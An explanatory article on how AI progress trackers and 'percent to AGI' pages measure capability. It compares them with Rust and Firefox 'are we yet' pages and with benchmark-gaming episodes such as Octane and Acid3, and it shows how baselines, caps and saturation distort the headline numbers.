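# AI capability trackers: what "are we there yet" pages measure and how they mislead

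## What is an AI progress tracker?

An AI progress tracker is a public web page that shows how far artificial intelligence has come towards some goal, and is updated as new AI models come out. The goal may be narrow, such as repairing faults in software, or broad, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Companies run some of these pages, universities and research groups run others, and a few are hobby projects. The result may appear as a ranking, a score, a level, a percentage or the hands of a clock. AI trackers resemble the older "are we yet" pages, which programmers keep to show whether a piece of software, such as the Rust language, is ready for a given use.

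### The basic terms

Most trackers are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. For instance, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right, so a model that scores 93% on GPQA Diamond has answered about 184 questions correctly.

That figure is easier to interpret next to a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a group of experts scored 81.2%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. OpenAI's o3 passed that baseline in late 2024, and the best score reached 93% in 2025. Models at that level are called frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given date. Models lose that status quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and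 is far from one now.

A score also depends on the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits testers use to run a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons, has a benchmark of office work called AA-Briefcase. Its harness gives the model a tool for running code, no internet access and up to 500 turns per task. The same model might well score differently with other tools or a lower turn limit. For this reason, Stanford HAI included only results from one common harness in its ranking on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

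Some scores are based on people's preferences instead of an answer key. An Elo rating, for example, is computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons, as in chess. On the website Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to Elo's method. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and OpenAI's 1,481. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. With a 22-point lead, that share is about 53%, so the higher-rated model would still lose nearly half the votes.

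A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with more than 12,000 questions, is close to saturation. In early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and just over 91%.

### Four steps behind every tracker

The makers of a tracker choose tests, run them or collect scores others have published, combine the scores, and state a verdict. Each step involves a choice that the page may not show.

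The tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index are mostly text-based and mostly in English. The company measures speech and other languages separately. It explains this on its methodology page, but someone who sees only the number in a headline can't know it.

A tracker's choice of source can change a model's score by more than the difference between rival models. For *Killed by LLM*, a list of benchmarks that AI has beaten, the developer known as R0bk looked up scores for one model, Qwen-2.5-72B-instruct, on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The model's makers reported 83.1, Stanford's testing project HELM reported 79.0, and a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 38.7. Part of that gap probably arose because Hugging Face used only the hardest problems in MATH, which would mean that the scores came from different tests with the same name. R0bk uses the model developer's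 reported score wherever there is one. Stanford HAI also assumes that company-reported results are accurate, although the chapter that states this assumption mentions cases in which independent testers got lower scores than the developers had.

Even a single benchmark score combines results, since a plain percentage counts easy and hard tasks equally. When a tracker uses several benchmarks, its makers must also decide how much each should count. Artificial Analysis gives coding a quarter of the weight in its index. A software firm might want coding to count for more and a law firm for much less, which could put different models at the top of their rankings.

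How close AI appears to be to a goal can depend on the scale used. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but later in the same chapter it reports that the best model solves 76.8% of the tasks. The "close to 100%" figure comes from a chart that shows scores as a percentage of the human baseline, while 76.8% is the share of tasks solved. A reader who remembered only "close to 100%" would think that models could solve almost all the tasks.

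### The families of trackers

Today's pages fall into six families, though the borders are loose.

- Single-benchmark leaderboards rank models on one test, as the SWE-bench site does with real fault reports from the code-hosting service GitHub.
- Composite indices turn the results of several benchmarks into one number, as in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average.
- Level scales sort AI systems into named stages, like the "Levels of AGI" that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, which run from "Emerging" to "Superhuman".
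- Percent-complete scores state how much of the road to AGI lies behind us; the consultant Alan D. Thompson keeps one under the slightly misleading name of "conservative countdown to AGI".
- Countdowns show the time supposedly left, as does the AI Safety Clock of the Swiss business school IMD, on which midnight stands for AGI beyond human control.
- Lists of defeated benchmarks record the tests that AI has outgrown, and Killed by LLM is the best-known example (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots).

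The time horizon, a well-known measure from the research organisation METR, fits none of these categories neatly. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes with a given probability.

Killed by LLM lists a benchmark as dead once it can no longer help to answer the question "Can AI do X?", though R0bk adds that dead benchmarks remain useful tools. R0bk describes the site as "a bit of fun" and modelled it on Killed by Google, which lists the products Google has shut down. UMBC Center for AI's *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems* (2025) notes that the list goes back to 2018. Anyone may propose an entry, with the benchmark's original and final scores, the model that first saturated it, and links to the evidence.

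Whether a benchmark is dead is open to dispute. The list includes ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classes both as unsaturated. These judgements are compatible because one model can meet R0bk's standard while the other leading models still trail that model by a measurable distance. A bigger limitation is that the list includes only beaten benchmarks. It can only grow, and its length doesn't show how many tests models still fail.

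### Who reads them

Artificial Analysis is aimed at buyers. Its front page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, offers to help visitors "choose the best model and provider for your use case" and lists speed and cost next to the intelligence score. Journalists also use the index as a source of news. When a new version appeared in January 2026 with OpenAI's best model at 50 points, Anthropic's at 49 and Google's at 48, The Decoder reported a three-way tie.

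Model developers also read trackers and are sometimes customers. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Akhtar and colleagues write that benchmark scores increasingly shape investment and policy, among other things, and warn that saturated benchmarks can mislead people about differences between models. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what matters* that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments that use "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks".

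Forecasters want a tracker to show when the pace of progress is changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a method of combining benchmark scores. In simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Epoch AI suggests that it could give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. Real benchmark data are patchier than simulated data, so this result doesn't establish that the method would work as well in practice.

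### Why the tests keep changing

Epoch AI writes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the Rosetta Stone method, give the time as "years or even months". Once the best models all score near the top, chance and faulty questions can account for much of the remaining difference between them. If a tracker kept using such a test, its line would go flat while the models continued to improve.

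How many benchmarks have reached that point depends on the definition. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) sets the mark at 80% accuracy, which had been passed on 27 of 52 benchmarks used to evaluate three model families. Akhtar and colleagues instead ask whether the leading models can still be told apart. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. A gap half the size of its standard error gives 0.78, and they count 0.7 or above as high saturation. By that standard, 29 of their 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

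Both counts come to about half, but they measure different things. Suppose the best model on a test scores 85% and the fifth-best scores 60%. The test is saturated under the 80% rule, yet it can still rank models. If five models all score 30% instead, the index is high, although none is close to solving the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

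Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index even faster than usual in 2026. In June it removed IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, "due to saturation" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In early September it removed GPQA Diamond, which it called an exceptional evaluation that models had now saturated. At the end of October it released a new version of the index, adding two tests, upgrading three and dropping three more. By then, no test from the June index remained in the same form.

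The company has also moved towards private tests, whose questions or answers it keeps from developers, and these now make up 60% of the index. It says this is to prevent gaming, and secrecy may well help with that, but it may do less to delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, which is too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks with larger test sets saturated less, probably because more questions allow finer distinctions between models.

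### Two questions

Readers come to these pages with one of two questions: "which model is better?" or "how close are we?"

Giving models the same relevant tests under the same conditions is enough to show which is better. The tests can change later, as long as every model then takes the new ones. When Artificial Analysis replaced tests in its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse. Buyers could still compare models within the new version, but anyone using the top score to measure progress would have seen AI's ability appear to fall by about a third.

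To answer "How close are we?", a tracker needs scores that stay comparable from year to year and tests that cover the whole goal, including the parts that are hard to test. It also needs some reason to think that a model with high scores can do the work itself. With the October version, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, meant to follow capability over time on one continuous scale. Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks on one scale for much the same reason. But a continuous scale has no end point marked on it. Epoch AI states that its index has no maximum, so a model's scores can rise year after year, and nobody can say how far is left to go until somebody decides where the end point is.

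## How do "are we yet" pages for Rust and Firefox work, and does the idea carry over to AI?

"Are we yet" pages show how close a software project is to a goal, and a few of them can show this exactly. In July 2025, one page at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached 100% because developers had finished every item the page counted. It is hard to imagine an AI tracker reaching 100% in that sense. But many software pages can't show progress exactly either, and these most resemble AI trackers.

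### Are We Fast Yet

The tradition goes back to Are We Fast Yet, a page about Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. According to Mozilla's *AreWeFastYet Improvements*, the page began as a "demotivational joke" during the development of Firefox 4, and at first it only said "No". Then the JavaScript team added graphs comparing Firefox's speed with that of rival browsers, and the page became a strong motivator. The team wanted to make the lines cross and could see the gap shrink with each improvement to the code.

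An analysis on Mozilla's wiki attributes the page's success to convenient benchmarks and a clear goal. The benchmarks were easy to choose because everybody already used two, SunSpider and V8, and Mozilla then released a third, Kraken. They ran quickly, gave fairly repeatable times, and worked on a developer's own machine. The goal was to match or beat the other browsers, so the target moves whenever a rival gets faster.

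After Firefox 4 came out, the team also used the page to spot changes that had slowed Firefox down, which was easy because it ran the tests every 30 minutes. But the graphs now showed so much recent detail that the long-term trend was hard to see, and the team had to redesign them to show the full history as well as the latest results.

### The checklist behind Are We Async Yet

Rust is a programming language with roots at Mozilla, and its users adopted the habit. *Are we 'are we' yet?*, a blog post from 2016, named three Rust pages and suggested the tradition's own status was "Getting There". A later community list, ecosyste.ms' *Awesome list of "Are We *thing* Yet" for Rust*, has 15 entries on subjects from bioinformatics to space.

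Are We Async Yet has one of the most definite answers. It tracks async/await, a way of writing programs that can do other work while waiting for something, such as a reply from a server. The Rust project owns the page. According to its project description on ecosyste.ms, people write the main content by hand, and a program adds data from GitHub, where Rust's developers discuss bugs and planned features.

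*Are we async yet?* mainly lists the features that async/await needed, each with the version of Rust that first included it. The earliest arrived in Rust 1.26. In November 2019, Rust's developers "stabilised" the async/await syntax itself, meaning that they put it into the regular release of the language, with Rust 1.39. From then on, the page's answer was "Yes!"

Rust's developers could give such a plain answer because they had agreed on what would count. *Async Foundations* lists the responsible working group's conditions for stabilisation. For example, existing libraries such as tokio and hyper had to move to the new system without losing speed, and several people new to this style of programming had to review the handbook. In May 2018, the developer known as withoutboats also opened a public GitHub issue, *Tracking issue for async/await (RFC 2394)*, with a checklist of 11 tasks, 10 of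 which are now ticked. A label on the issue assigns the decision to Rust's language team.

Even so, "yes" meant less than a newcomer might have assumed. A month before the release, Rust Blog's *AsyncAwait WG Focus Issues* (2019) described a large backlog of bugs, including strange error messages and poor performance, often with no clear order of priority. The release announcement, Rust Blog's *Async await stable* (2019), called the feature a kind of "Minimum Viable Product". More than two years later, Rust Blog's *async in 2022* (2022) described how async programming ought to work and said there was still a lot to do before it worked that way.

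Users noticed the gap as well. In *Rust Async Lately*, Worley (2023) advised people to avoid async Rust unless they really needed it, because it relied heavily on unfinished outside libraries.

The page's answer was still correct, because it was only about whether the syntax had shipped. But nearly four years after the "yes", a reasonable person could still say that writing asynchronous software in Rust wasn't really comfortable. That also depends on whether things such as the libraries, documentation and error messages are ready, which is a matter of judgement in a way that shipping a feature is not.

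### The grades on Are We Web Yet

Are We Web Yet deals with that second kind of question, which *About AWWY* phrases as "Can I use Rust to do web development (yet)?"

The site's first version, by Chris Morgan, listed the available packages. By early 2016 there were too many. Benjamin Kampmann, posting as ben (2016), explained in *We are back, baby!* that a complete list would have made the site hard to use and maintain. Progress had also been uneven. Some parts of Rust web development had grown quickly while others still lacked features, support or stability, so a single answer no longer worked. The rebuilt site gave a more nuanced answer on its front page and graded each topic separately. It also included users' comments on individual packages, because a version number doesn't reveal much about what a package is like to work with.

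Volunteer curators assign one of seven grades, from "basically non-existent" to "stable, tested and mature". They don't use a formula, so each grade is an informed opinion. Are We Learning Yet, which covers machine learning in Rust, uses red, yellow and green, and its *About* page says there "isn't a strong science behind the color-coding".

The answer at the top of *Are we web yet?* is now "Yes! And it's freaking fast!" Further down, the curators add that Rust has no dominant web framework on the level of Django or Rails, which give programmers in other languages most of what they need in one bundle. They write that Rust may not be for people who expect that "just yet". The answer therefore depends on what the reader needs, and the page has 25 topics to help them check whether Rust is ready for them.

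The headline on *Are we game yet?* is more guarded: "Almost. We have the blocks, bring your own glue." Its curators list packages in 21 categories, including 63 game engines and frameworks. That count shows that many people have tried to build an engine, but not whether any of the engines is good enough for a commercial game.

A game development book published by Packt disagrees with the "Almost", arguing that Rust programmers have all the tools JavaScript developers had a few years ago, and far more than game developers have had for most of their history. The book concedes that Rust may not yet have an equivalent of Unity or Unreal, two widely used game engines, but argues that a language doesn't need one to be ready. More facts about Rust wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is over what counts as ready.

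Some of these pages have criteria that are very easy to meet. The answer on Are We In Space Yet is "Yes!" because there is some Rust in space. The answer on Are We Bio Yet is also "Yes!", although many of the projects are unfinished.

*Are we GUI Yet?*, which covers graphical user interfaces (the windows, buttons and text boxes of ordinary programs), is the most cautious of the main pages. Its verdict is "The roots aren't deep but the seeds are planted." The catalogue below it on the page includes one package that is unmaintained, according to its own description, and another marked as deprecated.

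In *A 2025 Survey of Rust GUI Libraries*, the blogger boringcactus (2025) tested the entries in that catalogue on a Windows computer by trying to build the same small program with each, one that shows a line of text and a box for changing it. Of the first 14 entries in alphabetical order, three would not build, one of them with 1,058 errors. Four more weren't meant for Windows desktop programs. The other seven displayed the text and the box, though with one of them anything typed into the box came out backwards.

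The blogger also tried a screen reader, which blind users depend on, and the usual method of typing Japanese. Only one of the 14 libraries, Dioxus, handled both of these and the basic task. This was one person's test on one operating system, and it disadvantaged libraries that take longer to set up but suit larger projects. Still, "the seeds are planted" seems a fair summary and a better guide than the length of the list.

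### Counting what is left

Some projects don't need curators because people can count their progress. *XBL In Firefox* (Grinstead, 2017) describes one such project, the removal of XBL, a markup language that defined how parts of Firefox's interface looked and behaved. Mozilla's developers decided to remove it because it had a number of problems and newer web standards were becoming able to replace it. The project's page was called Are We XBL Still, so the goal was to be able to answer "no".

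At the start there were 300 "bindings", the individual components written in XBL. In October 2019, *XUL/XBL Replacement Newsletter 17* (Grinstead, 2019) announced that none were left after two years of steady work.

Are We Glean Yet similarly tracked Firefox's move from its old system for collecting data about how the browser runs to Mozilla's newer one, Glean. The page reached 100% on 9 July 2025. Quèze (2025) reports in *Are we Glean yet?* that developers had by then migrated or removed 2,086 "probes", each of which records one kind of measurement. The final push took more than 419 patches, reviewed by 75 people. Mozilla's *Removing Telemetry Probes*, part of the Firefox documentation, confirms that all the old probes have sent their data through Glean since July 2025.

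Counts like these are about as reliable as progress numbers get, but they weigh every item equally, although some take far more work than others. When seven of the 300 XBL bindings remained, the job was 98% complete by the count. But those seven included the text box and the pop-up panel, and one conversion ran into a performance problem that took several people to solve.

The wider project wasn't finished when the counter reached zero, either. Firefox still contained the code that made XBL work, and the task of removing it, bdahl's *[meta] Remove XBL implementation*, was still open in 2025. With Glean, the developers planned to keep sending data to the old system for about a year after reaching 100%, and then remove the dead code. But they could list these remaining jobs, and nobody can yet do that for AGI.

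### Half the pages are dead

Software trackers also go wrong, most often because people stop maintaining them. In January 2026, Mozilla's *Areweyet* listed 27 live trackers and, under the heading "Are we dead yet?", 26 that were no longer maintained. The unmaintained ones include Are We Concurrent Yet, one of the three Rust pages in the 2016 blog post.

It would be unfair to count all 26 as failures, because a page about the rollout of a new Firefox component has no purpose once the rollout is over. The list doesn't distinguish pages that served their purpose from abandoned ones. The live half has problems too. Four of the 27 entries have only question marks where the owner's name should be. Are We XBL Still is on the live list more than six years after its count reached zero. Are We Fast Yet is also there, although its original software is marked "NOT MAINTAINED ANYMORE" on GitHub, with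 a pointer to a successor.

### Octane

Readers can usually tell when a page has been neglected, but it is harder to tell when developers have made a benchmark unreliable by tuning their products to it.

In August 2012, Google released Octane, a set of speed tests for JavaScript engines. Chromium Blog's *Octane* (2012) called it "the JavaScript benchmark suite for the modern web". Google's developers thought most existing benchmarks were too artificial, so they took five new tests from well-known web applications and libraries. Mozilla Hacks' *No Single Benchmark for the Web* responded within days. It welcomed the real code in the suite but said that title claimed a lot for a single benchmark, since somebody always has to pick which code to run.

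Octane was useful at first. *Retiring Octane*, by the team that develops Google's V8 JavaScript engine and made the older V8 benchmark, describes how Octane encouraged the team and its competitors to speed up heavy computation and avoid long pauses. By 2015, however, most engines had the improvements that a high score required, and raising the score further did less and less for real web pages. When the V8 team compared Octane with how browsers load sites such as Facebook and Wikipedia, they found that Octane made quite different demands on the engine.

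Some changes even raised the score while slowing down real software. One was aggressive inlining, in which an engine copies small functions into the places that use them, to save the time spent calling them. This improved Octane scores, but on real pages it used more memory and took longer to compile. A change to memory management that helped on Octane slowed down websites built with the Ember framework. An engine could also gain about 15% on Octane by exploiting a bug in one of the tests, which benefited nobody.

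In 2017, Google's V8 team stopped recommending Octane, the company's own benchmark. By then they had already begun to measure speed on real pages. In a post about the change, they quoted the adage "what gets measured gets improved", and the problem with Octane was that engineers had improved exactly what it measured. The team had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a Google benchmark, so their account carries more weight than a competitor's would.

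The benchmarks on Are We Fast Yet had much the same fate. Browser makers dropped SunSpider after engineers found ways around its limitations. The V8 suite became the basis of Octane, and the V8 team later named Kraken as another benchmark with similar problems. These tests helped Mozilla's developers while Firefox was behind, but became a distraction once the engines had caught up with each other. JetStream's *in depth* describes a benchmark that combines parts of these older tests with newer ones.

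### Acid3

Acid3 has a similar history, which included a public race between browsers for a high score. Ian Hickson wrote the test in 2008 for the Web Standards Project, a group that wanted browsers to follow common standards. The test checked a selection of web features and gave each browser a score from 0 to 100.

Within weeks, the teams behind Opera and WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, were racing to reach 100. In WebKit's *Scenes from an Acid Test*, a developer recalls that the WebKit team heard one Wednesday morning that Opera was about to announce a score of 98, then realised they had fixes in progress for most of what remained. According to updates in Slashdot's *Acid3 Race In Full Swing, Opera Overtakes Safari* (2008), Opera reached 100 on 26 March and a public build of WebKit had done so by the next day. BetaNews' *Safari for Mac, Opera for Windows both claim 100% on Acid3*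 reports that the teams posted their screenshots within the same hour.

David Baron, a Mozilla developer, thought it more telling to compare the browsers people were using before the race. Baron (2008) gave Acid3 scores for the versions current in April 2007, when browser makers learned of the first of the bugs behind the test. Firefox got 52 or 53, Opera 46, Safari 39 and Internet Explorer 12. Firefox had therefore done best when nobody was preparing for the test, but it was not one of the two browsers that won. Baron had an obvious interest in pointing this out, but the argument is good, because a team can't tune its browser to a test that doesn't exist yet.

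Firefox scored below 100 on Acid3 for years, largely by choice. *Mythbusting*, a post about Firefox 4, explains that it stayed at 97 because it lacked SVG Fonts, a way of describing the shapes of letters. Mozilla engineer Boris Zbarsky said that Opera and WebKit had built "basically just enough to pass Acid3", and that doing the same in Firefox wouldn't benefit users, who already had a better way to download fonts. The group in charge of the SVG standard later decided to remove SVG Fonts from its core.

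In September 2011, the test's developers removed the parts that were no longer relevant, and Firefox 4's score rose from 97 to 100 without any change to the browser. During the race, WebKit had risen to 93 in the same way, after a correction to Hickson's test, which had required behaviour that would have broken some web pages. Both corrections were reasonable, but a plot of the scores over time would have shown progress in browsers that had not changed.

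The web designer Eric Meyer objected to the whole idea of the test. In *Acid Redux*, Meyer (2008) called it "something of a Potemkin village", because passing a few obscure checks from many standards doesn't show that a browser supports any of them well. He wanted exhaustive tests for each standard, with difficult combined tests only at the end.

A piece on The Web Standards Project's site (2008) defended the race, arguing that the real winners were web developers, who got more powerful features and more consistent browsers. One reader replied to Meyer that Internet Explorer 8 might never have gained some of its features if an earlier Acid test hadn't bundled them together. Both sides can be right, since a score can be good at getting people to work on something even if it is a poor measure of how much they have done.

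### Five points of comparison

How far AI resembles any of these cases depends on whether people agree on what counts as finished, whether they know which parts are needed, whether someone is responsible for each part, whether finished parts stay finished, and whether anyone is optimising for the tracker.

| | A feature or clean-up (async/await, XBL) | Ecosystem readiness (Rust for web or games) | Browser speed (Are We Fast Yet) | General AI ability |
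|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed finish line? | Yes | No, it depends on the user | Only a relative one: beat the rivals | No |
| Known list of parts? | Yes | Roughly; curators revise it | A list of tests, but not of everything people do on the web | No agreed list |
| Someone responsible for each part? | Yes, usually by name | For each package, but not for the gaps between packages | Yes, for each engine | For each test and each model, but rarely for an ability |
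| Does "done" stay done? | Yes, apart from later bugs | Not always; people abandon packages | No; rivals improve and new code can slow an engine down | Not reliably; beaten tests give way to harder ones |
| Optimised for the tracker? | Yes, but harmlessly | Little sign of it | Yes, and sometimes harmfully | Often, and it can mislead |

When Firefox's last XBL bindings were removed, Grinstead could name the people who had removed each one. AI developers can set up a team to work on coding or mathematics, but training changes many of a model's abilities at once, and nobody can complete "common sense" as a separate task. AI also has no equivalent of Rust's language team. People have proposed definitions of AGI, some with lists of parts, but no body has the authority to adopt one and later announce that the work is complete.

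The row on optimisation is probably the most important. Mozilla's developers worked hard to bring the number of XBL bindings to zero, which did no harm because removing bindings was the goal. Octane's score was only a stand-in for the speed of real web pages, so engineers could raise it without speeding up those pages. AI benchmarks are also stand-ins. A developer who tunes a model to a set of science questions may raise its score without making it better at science. Artificial Analysis keeps many of its tests private for that reason.

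The two cases also differ at the top of the scale. When the Glean team reached 100%, they congratulated each other and started on the clean-up. When AI models saturated GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index, and nobody took the high scores to mean that AI's progress in science was complete.

### What carries over to AI

The continuous measurement behind Are We Fast Yet has already carried over to AI, where leaderboards compare models instead of browsers. Both are good at showing which competitor is ahead and when a new version has got worse, but their tests become less useful over time.

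A checklist carries over to AI only for questions about product features. Whether a model accepts images or can run code is much like whether Rust has async/await. Once somebody ships the feature, the answer is yes. That answer doesn't show how well the model understands images. Similarly, async/await shipped years before users were happy with async Rust. No such checklist exists for AGI, because people haven't agreed on what should be on it.

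Curated grades suit AI despite their lack of rigour. Legal work for AI, like games for Rust, has many parts that improve at different speeds, and whether the technology is ready depends on who is asking and what they need. The Rust curators handle this by grading each topic separately and explaining for whom the answer is "not yet". The "Levels of AGI" scale from Google DeepMind's researchers has a similar design. The grades are still opinions, and their quality depends on the curators' judgement and the effort they put into keeping the grades up to date.

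The count of remaining work doesn't carry over to AI. Mozilla could state a percentage for Glean because its developers could find every old probe in Firefox's code and divide the number they had dealt with by the total. AGI has no comparable list of items to count, so anyone who publishes a percentage has to decide first what the total includes.

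## How does a page arrive at "percent of the way to AGI"?

In mid-June 2026, three pages put AI at 100%, 97% and 57% of the way to AGI. AGI.CLOCK, a small open-source site that compares AI with people on six benchmarks, showed 100%. Alan D. Thompson's countdown showed 97%, which was his personal judgement. The 57% came from researchers who listed mental abilities and graded GPT-5, a 2025 model, on each one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also rates AI against human abilities but gives no overall percentage.

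GPT-5's age explains part of the gap between these numbers. Most of the rest comes from differences in how the trackers' makers define AGI.

### Six benchmarks and a cap

AGI.CLOCK defines AGI as AI that beats an "expert human" score on all six of its benchmarks at once. Its index is a weighted average of AI's progress on each benchmark, capped at 100%. Progress seems to mean the best AI score divided by the human score, so the formula is

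index = Σ *w* × min(1, AI score / human score)

where *w* is the weight of each benchmark and the weights add up to 1. These were the figures on 13 June 2026:

| Benchmark | Best AI score | "Expert human" score | Ratio | Ratio after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 85% | 85% | 1.00 | 1 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 95% | 92% | 1.03 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 47.6% | 5% | 9.52 | 1 |
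| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.6% | 69.3% | 1.37 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 89.6% | 85% | 1.05 | 1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 91.6% | 78% | 1.17 | 1 |

All six scores were 1, so their average was 1, the index showed 100%, and the site announced that AI had reached the threshold. The site doesn't list its weights, but any weights would have given the same result that day. The site counted ARC-AGI-2 as "exceeded" although AI had only matched the human score and the site's definition requires AI to surpass people.

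Without the cap, and with equal weights, the six ratios would average about 252%. FrontierMath alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of that, and the other five average 113%. The cap is sensible because it stops one enormous ratio from making up for failure everywhere else. But it also hides mistakes, because human scores of 5% and 47% on FrontierMath both give a capped ratio of 1, so nobody could tell from the index that one of the baselines was far too low.

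### How well do people do on FrontierMath?

The 5% does look far too low. Epoch AI, which released FrontierMath, held a competition at MIT to test people on it. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team.

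The competition used a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark does. Adjusting for that raised the two figures to about 30% and 52%, and the post suggests a human baseline of 30–50%. Its author isn't sure the adjustment works. The same method estimates that OpenAI's o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%.

This is what each figure would do to AGI.CLOCK's calculation, with equal weights:

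| Human score on FrontierMath | Ratio | Average without the cap | Index with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (AGI.CLOCK) | 9.52 | 252% | 100% |
| 19% (average team) | 2.51 | 136% | 100% |
| 35% (any of the eight teams) | 1.36 | 116% | 100% |
| 50% (top of the suggested range) | 0.95 | 110% | 99.2% |

Only the last row changes the index, and by less than a point, but it would reverse the verdict because AI would no longer be ahead on all six benchmarks.

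AI has since scored well above this range. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a major update, released the day before AGI.CLOCK's reading, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the updated version's main set of problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The human teams worked on the older version, so the comparison isn't exact, but 87% is far above 50%. AGI.CLOCK therefore combined a human score that was much too low with an AI score that was soon out of date, and its index would have shown 100% on this benchmark either way.

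### Why human baselines differ

A human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. At MIT, each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or roughly an hour of one person's time per problem. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, so the teams would probably have scored higher with a week. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI. The best teams won prizes of up to $1,000, and everyone else got $150. No team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects, so even the winners had to attempt some problems outside their field.

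The choice between an average person and the best of a group can matter even more. The average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But each task was solved by at least two people, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The human score is therefore 60% for the average person or 100% for the group combined. AGI.CLOCK's "expert" score of 85% matches neither, and "expert" is a poor label for a test whose makers chose tasks that ordinary people find relatively easy. AI's score, also 85%, is well above the average person's but below the group's.

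GPQA has at least four published human scores. AGI.CLOCK uses 69.3% for GPQA Diamond, while Stanford HAI gives 81.2%. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2026) gives two scores for the larger GPQA set from which the Diamond questions come: 65% for people with a PhD in the relevant subject and 34% for people with a PhD in another subject. Current models beat all four scores, so the choice of score no longer affects whether AI passes, but it would have changed the date on which AI "passed" by a year or more.

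### Thompson's countdown

Thompson's page defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the median human. The page's example of a median human is an imaginary 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100, and can make coffee in a strange kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture. The page also gives a stricter definition, a machine at least as good as a human "in every aspect". The two definitions are quite different, since the median human isn't good at everything.

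When something important happens in AI, Thompson decides whether to raise the number, using no formula, and writes a short note. In February 2025, the countdown went from 88% to 90% when the company Figure presented Helix, a system that controls humanoid robots. It reached 94% that April, after a demonstration of a robot working in a home, and was still there in July. It rose to 98% in July 2026 and has been at 99% since September 2026.

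Readers can use the notes to check how consistent these decisions are. In July 2024, Thompson added a point when Google DeepMind's systems performed at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The number didn't change when models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level a year later.

A reasonable explanation for this is that Thompson wants AI to match the median human, who couldn't win any medal, and that by 2025 the abilities still missing were mostly physical. Getting better at mathematics doesn't help an AI with tasks like assembling a wardrobe. But by that reasoning, it is hard to see why the silver medal added a point.

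The number is also a poor guide to the pace of progress. It rose by 38 points in the 18 months to December 2024 and by only 11 in the next 21 months, which makes it look as if AI slowed down dramatically. I would not conclude that it did, because only 12 points were left on the scale at the end of 2024.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and gives each one 10% of the total score.

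| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

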